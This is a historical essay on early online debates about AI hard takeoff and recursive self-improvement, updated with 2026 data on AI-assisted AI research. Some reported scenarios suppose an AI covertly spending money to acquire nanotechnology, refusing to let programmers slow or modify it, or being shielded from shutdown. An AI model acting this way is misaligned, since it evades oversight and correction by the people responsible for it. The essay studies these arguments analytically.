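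Robert Bradbury challenged the hardware claim by estimating how much of the Internet an AI would need to match one person. He put a human brain at 10^16 operations per second or more, and the Internet at 10^19, assuming ten billion machines that each performed a billion operations per second. The AI would therefore need to take over about one machine in a thousand, which Bradbury doubted it could do because most machines were behind firewalls. His figure of ten billion machines was generous, at more than one for every person on Earth. With one billion, the AI would need one in a hundred.

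He then argued that even this wouldn't be enough. Humans have human-level intelligence and don't understand themselves well enough to redesign themselves. An AI at that level would also have no spare capacity to make copies of itself, test them and discard the failures.

The comparison with humans does not fit a seed AI, which can read its own source code. Bradbury's other objection is stronger. An AI that uses all its hardware to think has to slow down or stop to test a new version. It can test small parts with little computing power, but a new architecture may show its value only when the whole system runs.

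Hal Finney objected that the plan could be circular, because the AI might need the Internet to become superhuman but need superhuman skill to run on something as slow and unreliable as the Internet. He suggested that the problem could be avoided if the AI had to be superhuman only at designing software, as an "idiot savant". Yudkowsky's reply was more conciliatory than his answer to Jones. He said that if the AI was too dumb to use the Internet, its makers would have to wait until they could buy a large enough supercomputer.

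He didn't expect a long wait, because he thought software was more likely than hardware to cause a delay. Given "a smooth rate of progress", the AI would be capable of a takeoff on the Internet only a month or two before it was capable of one on the fastest supercomputer. After another month or two, it would be capable of one on the machine where its programmers had developed it. In 1998, though, he had expected a long bottleneck just before the breakthrough. If the AI got stuck between two of these thresholds, the gap between them could be years instead of a month or two.

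### Whether slowness would be better

Samantha Atkins joined the thread on 28 May. She wrote that the fast path assumed "a lot of 'friggin magic'", because people would have to build a true AI, make it superintelligent, and give it wisdom and Friendliness. She preferred gradual augmentation of humans, which might preserve things like compassion, and warned that a miscalculation with the fast path would be "completely catastrophic".

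Yudkowsky answered that the fast path required only a threshold beyond which an AI "flashes off to superintelligence in relatively short order", not magic. He described the slow path, which he called "screamingly anthropomorphic", as one where people build a human-equivalent AI and it then "basically hangs around in the same place for the next fifty years".

Samantha Atkins hadn't proposed that an AI would get stuck at exactly the human level. Yudkowsky's earlier argument against that idea doesn't apply to an AI that keeps improving over twenty years, or to people who gradually enhance themselves. His description of the fast path also stated his conclusion without giving a new reason to believe it.

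She objected that he used the word "anthropomorphic" too often. She doubted that anyone could build an AI that rapidly became superintelligent and was both Friendly and wise in the time he envisioned. She also hoped his forecast wouldn't come true, because she thought most people would be unhappy with a "SysOp", a superintelligence that ran the world as a system operator runs a computer, even if it meant well.

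The next day, Yudkowsky wrote that the original question was whether a hard takeoff was possible, not whether a slow Singularity was desirable. He then argued that slowing down deliberately might not help, because a dangerous AI would not agree to slow down and let its programmers tinker with it. Even if every Friendly AI agreed to wait, somebody would eventually build one that didn't. And if the news became public, he thought, politicians would procrastinate forever.

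These points about a race between projects are serious, but they assume that a hard takeoff is possible. Yudkowsky also conceded that a slower takeoff would give programmers more time to work with a near-human AI. In his August message on milestones, he required a "controlled ascent" goal if the takeoff began before Friendliness was finished.

Brian Atkins answered that about 150,000 people were dying every day, so waiting ten years would mean some 550 million deaths. That is a reason to want a fast Singularity if it is safe, but it does not show whether one will be fast.

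### Nanotechnology by courier

Max More objected in 1998 that a fast mind must still wait for its experiments. His objection became more important in May 2001, because Yudkowsky gave Jones a timetable for getting from software to physical power. Companies were already synthesising custom DNA sequences and turning DNA into protein, so an AI that could predict how proteins fold could order the parts for Drexler's kind of nanotechnology by mail. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take "three or four days with FedEx", or one or two if the AI could spend millions of dollars without anyone noticing. He called this a slightly optimistic scenario.

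Bradbury's only objection was about money. He thought that an AI would have to be clever enough to become a millionaire without giving itself away, and that an early one would "have to save their pennies". He didn't ask how many rounds of orders it would need, though a hundred rounds of four days each would take more than a year. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI could "crack protein folding", which would remove one source of failed experiments, but knowing a protein's shape doesn't guarantee that a machine made from it will work.

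There was little criticism of this kind in these years, but Bradbury returned to it in May 2002. He imagined humanity adapting over about a thousand years, and considered a hard takeoff questionable "at least in the physical realm". Leitl conceded that there were "clearly kinetic limits to the rate of growth", but he expected exponential processes to become powerful very quickly. He thought that by building in space they could dim the Sun within a few years.

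### Limits nobody has met yet

List members also rarely returned to Hanson's question about diminishing returns. In July 2001 a member of the Extropians list suggested that intelligence might have a limit comparable to the speed of light, in which case growth would follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off. The writer added, "Not proposing, just considering."

Jones (2001) made this point more generally on 27 December in *how shall the singularity take off?*. He had been thinking for over a week about a remark by Yudkowsky about people "in denial of the hard-takeoff model", and he wanted to find equations for the alternatives. He thought the growth equation might contain terms that nobody knew about because they had always been zero at the growth rates seen so far.

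His idea is easy to illustrate with a term that is tiny rather than zero. Let *I* be intelligence, with people at 1, and suppose it grows at the rate

dI/dt = kI × (1 − I/1,000,000)

At the human level, the limit reduces growth by one part in a million, and no historical data would reveal it. Growth stops completely when *I* reaches a million. Past growth therefore can't rule out a ceiling. But a ceiling that high wouldn't prevent a hard takeoff, since the AI would pass the human level at almost full speed. The unknown term would slow the takeoff only if it became important not far above the human level.

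Jones's own example was a misguided AI that might try to stop the others from improving, much as some people try to turn back the advance of knowledge. The result could be a soft takeoff, or "a series of failed Spikelets before The Spike".

The replies did not deal with the speed of takeoff. In *Who Owns The Singularity?*, Molloy (2001) argued that very rich "nerds" would get the first chance to decide how AI developed. The novelist Charles Stross wondered whether a conscious AI could run on and belong to a limited company, so that nobody could simply switch it off.

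Yudkowsky had addressed the rate of growth in August, after Charles Hixson reread "Staring into the Singularity". Hixson started the essay's eighteen-month doubling time in March 2001, halved it for each doubling, and found that the curve "goes vertical" in March 2004. Yudkowsky replied that the series was only a metaphor, and that it started with human-equivalent AI. From that point, he wrote, the curve would probably go vertical in "a couple of weeks, not a couple of years", because better software and extra hardware should easily be enough. He gave no equation for this shorter estimate.

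### Goertzel, and the founding of SL4

Ben Goertzel was an unusual critic because he was building an AI himself. His company was developing a system called Webmind, and on 1 October 2000 he described its future on SL4, the mailing list Yudkowsky had founded.

Goertzel expected a society of many Webminds on the Internet. They would pay each other for answers, serve human customers and raise "baby" Webminds that needed teachers. They might be able to rewrite their own code in a decade or so. A selfish Webmind could gain an advantage over compassionate ones, so they would have to refuse to deal with it. He thought no global authority could keep selfish Webminds out, because nobody owned the Internet.

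In Goertzel's message, an AI that rewrites its own code is still one member of an economy and depends on the others. But he didn't argue that a single AI couldn't pull away. Ostracism works against a selfish Webmind only while it needs something from the others, and a hard takeoff would end that need.

On 24 October Yudkowsky summarised Goertzel as expecting a transhuman AI that grows slowly and "still operates within the context of a human economy". He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one even if Goertzel kept his forecast. The two had traded comments on SL4, but put off a fuller discussion until each could read more of the other's design. They were discussing kinds of self-modification on SL4 in February 2002, and in May 2003 Goertzel still described the key division in a debate about Friendly AI as between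 believers in hard and soft takeoffs.

The "SL" in SL4 stands for "Shock Level", Yudkowsky's scale for how people react to future technology. He explained in October 2000 that it measured "what *didn't* shock you anymore", not what you had heard of. Someone at level 2 could discuss exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". Level 4, the top of the scale, was for the Singularity, so the list's name described both its subject and its audience.

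Yudkowsky had tried a more selective list before. In *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he announced a group for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He approved each member and ruled out "futuristic debate, argument, or discussion of the Singularity proper". He feared that "enthusiastic idiots" would argue with every post on ideological grounds and drive everyone else away. Anyone who wanted to debate whether a future was desirable could use the Extropians list.

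SL4 allowed theoretical argument, but not on every question. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over revisiting the basics. The list's page for its chat room, SL4, described the chat as sometimes friendly to beginners, "unlike the SL4 mailing list".

Such rules save experienced members from answering the same question every week, but they also make some good questions unwelcome. A newcomer who asked why each gain in intelligence should lead to another would have been raising a basic point that Yudkowsky and Hanson had failed to settle. Goertzel's presence shows that SL4 didn't require agreement about takeoff, but the list probably discouraged people who thought the whole subject was misconceived and who might have challenged assumptions that both sides shared.

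Nearly all the other objections appeared on the Extropians list, which was more open. When Max More introduced an approval procedure in November 2000 to keep out troublemakers, Yudkowsky warned that barriers to new members would kill the list, and said he wanted stricter moderators instead. But the list's members were also friendly to the Singularity, and Sandberg complained in April 2001 that too many of their discussions of present problems ended with "The singularity will make it irrelevant".

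## How the designs and forecasts turned out

### A range that ended in 2020

By January 2001, Yudkowsky's expected date for the Singularity had moved closer. A reader, Jim Fehlinger, remembered it as 2035, then 2025, and now it was 2008. Yudkowsky answered on 17 January that "the range still goes up to 2020", but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a similar forecast published by the Singularity Institute, which expected its final-stage AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

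Yudkowsky gave Fehlinger several reasons for the change. He now thought he knew how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf cluster, which links ordinary computers into one machine. Nanotechnology had also advanced faster than he expected. And he had started asking how soon he needed to act to get things done before the Singularity, which favours an early date.

He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do one step at a time. He compared this to running a spreadsheet on 200-hertz processors, which would take a huge number of them at once. Applied to his 1996 figures, the cut would move the date for the necessary hardware from 2021 to between 2001 and 2006.

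No seed AI had been built by the end of 2020. By Yudkowsky's revised estimate, the hardware had been available for more than a decade, so either the estimate was too low or nobody knew how to write the program. In 2021 Yudkowsky criticised a forecast by Hans Moravec. He argued that Moravec had projected computing power well but didn't know two other things that the date of AI depends on: how fast people learn about algorithms, and how much computing power AI takes at each level of knowledge. Yudkowsky hadn't known either of these in 1996.

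Armstrong and Sotala studied a large collection of past AI predictions and found that the most common guess was 15 to 25 years ahead. Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of human-equivalent hardware in 25 years was therefore typical, but his 2001 forecast was unusually bold.

The nanotechnology that Yudkowsky had hoped to beat didn't arrive by 2010 either.

### What Yudkowsky took back

Yudkowsky later put a notice on his website asking readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), part of a series of essays about his own mistakes, dates the change to late 2002, more than a year after *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote that for six years he "hadn't been updating", meaning that he had learned he was wrong without changing what he planned to do. He then had to admit,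 "I don't know how to do this yet."

Yudkowsky had realised that a good argument for a course of action doesn't make it safe. A person could do everything they were supposed to do, he wrote, and "Nature was still allowed to kill you." This undercuts the argument in *The Plan to Singularity* that the world was in too much danger to be picky about the kind of Singularity it got, because even if building an AI quickly was the best option, the AI could still kill everyone.

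Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also thought the work would take so long that somebody else would build a powerful AI first. Yudkowsky replied that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI", although in February 2002 he had estimated that Friendliness was a tenth of the work. He thought his rivals were ignoring problems that looked like "automatic killers", so he saw no point in beating them with an AI that had the same problems. That was a reason not to compete with them, but it would not help if one of them built a powerful AI first.

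The institute's aim also changed. In 2001 it wanted to bring about an intelligence explosion. According to Timelines, in 2007 it stopped describing its purpose as creating a self-improving AI. By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues described its aim as reducing the risk that an intelligence explosion would cause a catastrophe.

*On Deference* argues that Yudkowsky's retraction is narrower than it looks. He has written at length about failing to see how dangerous AI was, but much less about getting the dates and the technical design wrong. As late as 2005, he was looking for a few "brilliant" people to build an AI from a newer version of his theory. He did bring up his teenage forecasts in 2021, but mostly to object to their use in arguments about other people's forecasts. The critic admits choosing bad predictions on purpose, and Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the earliest of them.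 But the criticism is useful because someone can learn that AI is dangerous and still be wrong about when or how people will build it.

### What he kept

Yudkowsky continued to expect a sudden takeoff. He argued the point with Hanson again in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. ("Foom" means a rapid rise in an AI's intelligence.) In a passage quoted in *On Deference*, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few new insights building "a brain in a box in a basement" until it was smart enough to reprogram itself. When Hanson asked how large a jump he meant, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, the economy might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week.

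Yudkowsky's reasons included the size of the human genome, which fits in less than a gigabyte, and the gap between people and chimpanzees, which he attributed to a small difference in brain architecture. The genome argument has held up in one respect, since the program that trains a modern AI is also fairly short. But a genome builds a brain that learns for years, and a training program needs enormous amounts of data and computing power. Hanson had argued that Yudkowsky was underrating both, and Hanson was right, although he didn't foresee the kind of AI that would use them.

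In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky agreed with Anders Sandberg that people had written several formulas for sudden speedups in economic growth but had made very little attempt to formalize Good's thesis. Fifteen years earlier, he and Hanson had expressed the self-improvement loop mathematically but disagreed about the shape of the functions. In 2013, he still believed in the loop, but he presented its strength as an open research question and no longer claimed that his own design answered it.

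### Training instead of programming

In 1998 Yudkowsky counted neural networks among AI's few big successes, and they turned out to be how people built capable systems. But his own design relied on handwritten modules.

Programmers of a large language model write a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts its training text well. They then train the network further on conversations and tasks, without writing a module for causality or a codic cortex. In 2000, Matt Gingell told Yudkowsky to start with "a burbling infant" and a powerful learning system, which was much closer to this method.

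The success of trained networks also changes what an AI would have to understand to redesign itself. In Yudkowsky's design, a seed AI could learn how its abilities worked by reading its code and the programmers' explanations included with it. A trained network's abilities are in its weights, which nobody wrote and come without explanations. Even a model that programs very well and can read all of its training code may be unable to explain why it is good at analogies. The record therefore refutes the claim that capable AI had to come from a hand-built program that understood itself, though someone could still build such a program.

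Yudkowsky did better with his idea that source code was AI's "ancestral savannah". Programs did become good at programming while they were still worse than people at many other things. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*, both from 2026, give different shares, but both report that the AI company Anthropic gets most of its code from its own model. The models learned to program from the vast amount of code people had already written and from tasks where a computer could check the answer, rather than through the special sense for code that Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI.

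### AI that helps to build AI

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where it works without any human involvement. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

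Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. None of the measured work had reached level 5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as the level where the AI would, on its own, find a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and deploy it.

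This is much better evidence than anyone had in 2001, but it comes from the company's own review of its work records. It also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the company makes progress. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the tasks, the next model might arrive hardly any sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a public test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers. Their success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, but Anthropic pointed out that such scores can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

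The Next Web reports that Anthropic found that once Claude was writing so much code, the people reviewing it became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the slow part of a process limits how much you gain by speeding up the rest. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the other 20% at their usual speed. The whole job then goes about 3.6 times faster, and it would go only five times faster even if the AI's part took no time.

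In this process, Claude writes code and runs experiments, and the company uses the results to train a new network. The old network stays as it was, so no program rewrites itself. This is closer to Good's line of machines, in which each designs the next, than to Yudkowsky's seed AI. Raj reports that Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a model building its successor with full autonomy. According to The Decoder, the company places itself at an earlier stage, where people still set the direction but a hundred of them could do the work of ten thousand or more.

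A seed AI could change a routine and run it at once, while a successor model needs a long training run on a very large computer, which makes the loop slower. The difference also affects the design in *Creating Friendly AI*, which relied on the AI judging any change to itself by its current goals. A successor gets its goals from its own training, so even if Claude had exactly the right goals, it would still have to get them into a different network, and Anthropic would have to let it.

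### Whether the loop feeds itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong this loop would have to be to keep accelerating by itself. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training an AI to a given level takes less computing power. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. Yudkowsky's 1998 argument that better design could make an AI far more intelligent on the same hardware now looks more plausible. But researchers' computing power was also growing during this period, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that efficiency gains have historically depended on that growth.

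In the model, efficiency affects further progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps to find more algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%:

- *a* is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of discovery
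- *b* is the effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery
- *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI capability.

The condition holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed.

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument fits the same formula if computer speed replaces efficiency. He assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of work, so *a* is 1, and that researchers speed up exactly as computers do, so *b* × *c* is also 1. The other rows use invented numbers.

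| Case | a | b × c | Total | Growth rate after a tenfold improvement, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's doubling argument | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 times |
| Ideas get harder to find, AI doesn't help | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 times |
| Ideas get harder to find, AI helps a little | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 times |
| Ideas get harder to find, AI helps more | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 times |

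With a total of 0.9, progress continues at a slowly falling rate. In 1998 Yudkowsky told Hanson that the equations ruled out such gradual progress. With a total of 1.1, growth eventually runs away, but this takes about 14 years if efficiency initially takes about a year to double. An AI could therefore pass the threshold long before anything resembling a hard takeoff.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated where the industry stands, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which scores AI models on a single scale. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The researchers estimate the actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI engineers report that the tools help them. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, and 15% to a fourfold gain.

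On this estimate, the loop exists but is too weak to sustain itself. The paper calls the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. There is also ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so the paper doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

It could also fall. AI may be able to do only some parts of research, for example because it lacks taste, and the rest would have to wait for people to do it. Research may also run short of data or of computing power for experiments. Hanson wrote in 1996 that most of the cost of progress comes from trying ideas out, and a company that needs a large computer for every serious experiment has much the same problem.

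### The case against runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence but disputes the assumption of runaway growth. He points out that even if an AI's intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore need faster-than-exponential growth to continue until machines are far more intelligent than humans. He thinks such an extraordinary claim requires correspondingly strong evidence.

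Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet the growth of crop yields slowed. Thorstad also cites the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research, and expects the productivity of AI research to fall too.

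He warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep so far. A well-known model from 1960, fitted to past population growth, predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

A possible reply comes from the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Its condition for acceleration already includes diminishing returns, as a value of *a* below 1, and they prevent acceleration only if the help from AI is too small to make up for them. Thorstad says his claim concerns what a fixed amount of research produces, but in a self-improvement loop the amount isn't fixed. If the next idea is twice as hard to find but the AI can do three times as much research, progress speeds up. Moore's law continued through the eighteenfold fall because companies kept putting more into research.

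So ideas getting harder to find doesn't refute an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that an explosion need not happen, though Good had claimed it would "unquestionably" follow. Thorstad's demand for sustained growth is harder to meet, because the 9% estimate describes only the present. Even if the figure rose above 15% next year, it would have to stay above the threshold through many further improvements to produce the explosion that Good and Yudkowsky described.

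### Takeoff after 25 years

In May 2001, Yudkowsky told Spike Jones that a seed AI would either take off or "hum around" without significantly affecting society. The AI systems of 2026 do neither. They write most of a leading company's software and help to design their successors, and companies spend part of what they earn on more computers. Yudkowsky could reply that these systems aren't seed AIs, because they don't redesign themselves. But he had also hoped to avoid any period in which people lived alongside AI of roughly human ability, and in many kinds of work that period has begun.

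Yudkowsky's central forecast about takeoff remains untested. No AI has had the chance to improve well past human intelligence without significant human input, since people still supervise even the work that Claude leads. The evidence from 2026 therefore can't show whether an AI working alone would improve rapidly, improve gradually or get stuck. His argument that an AI able to edit its own goals would choose to keep them is also untested.
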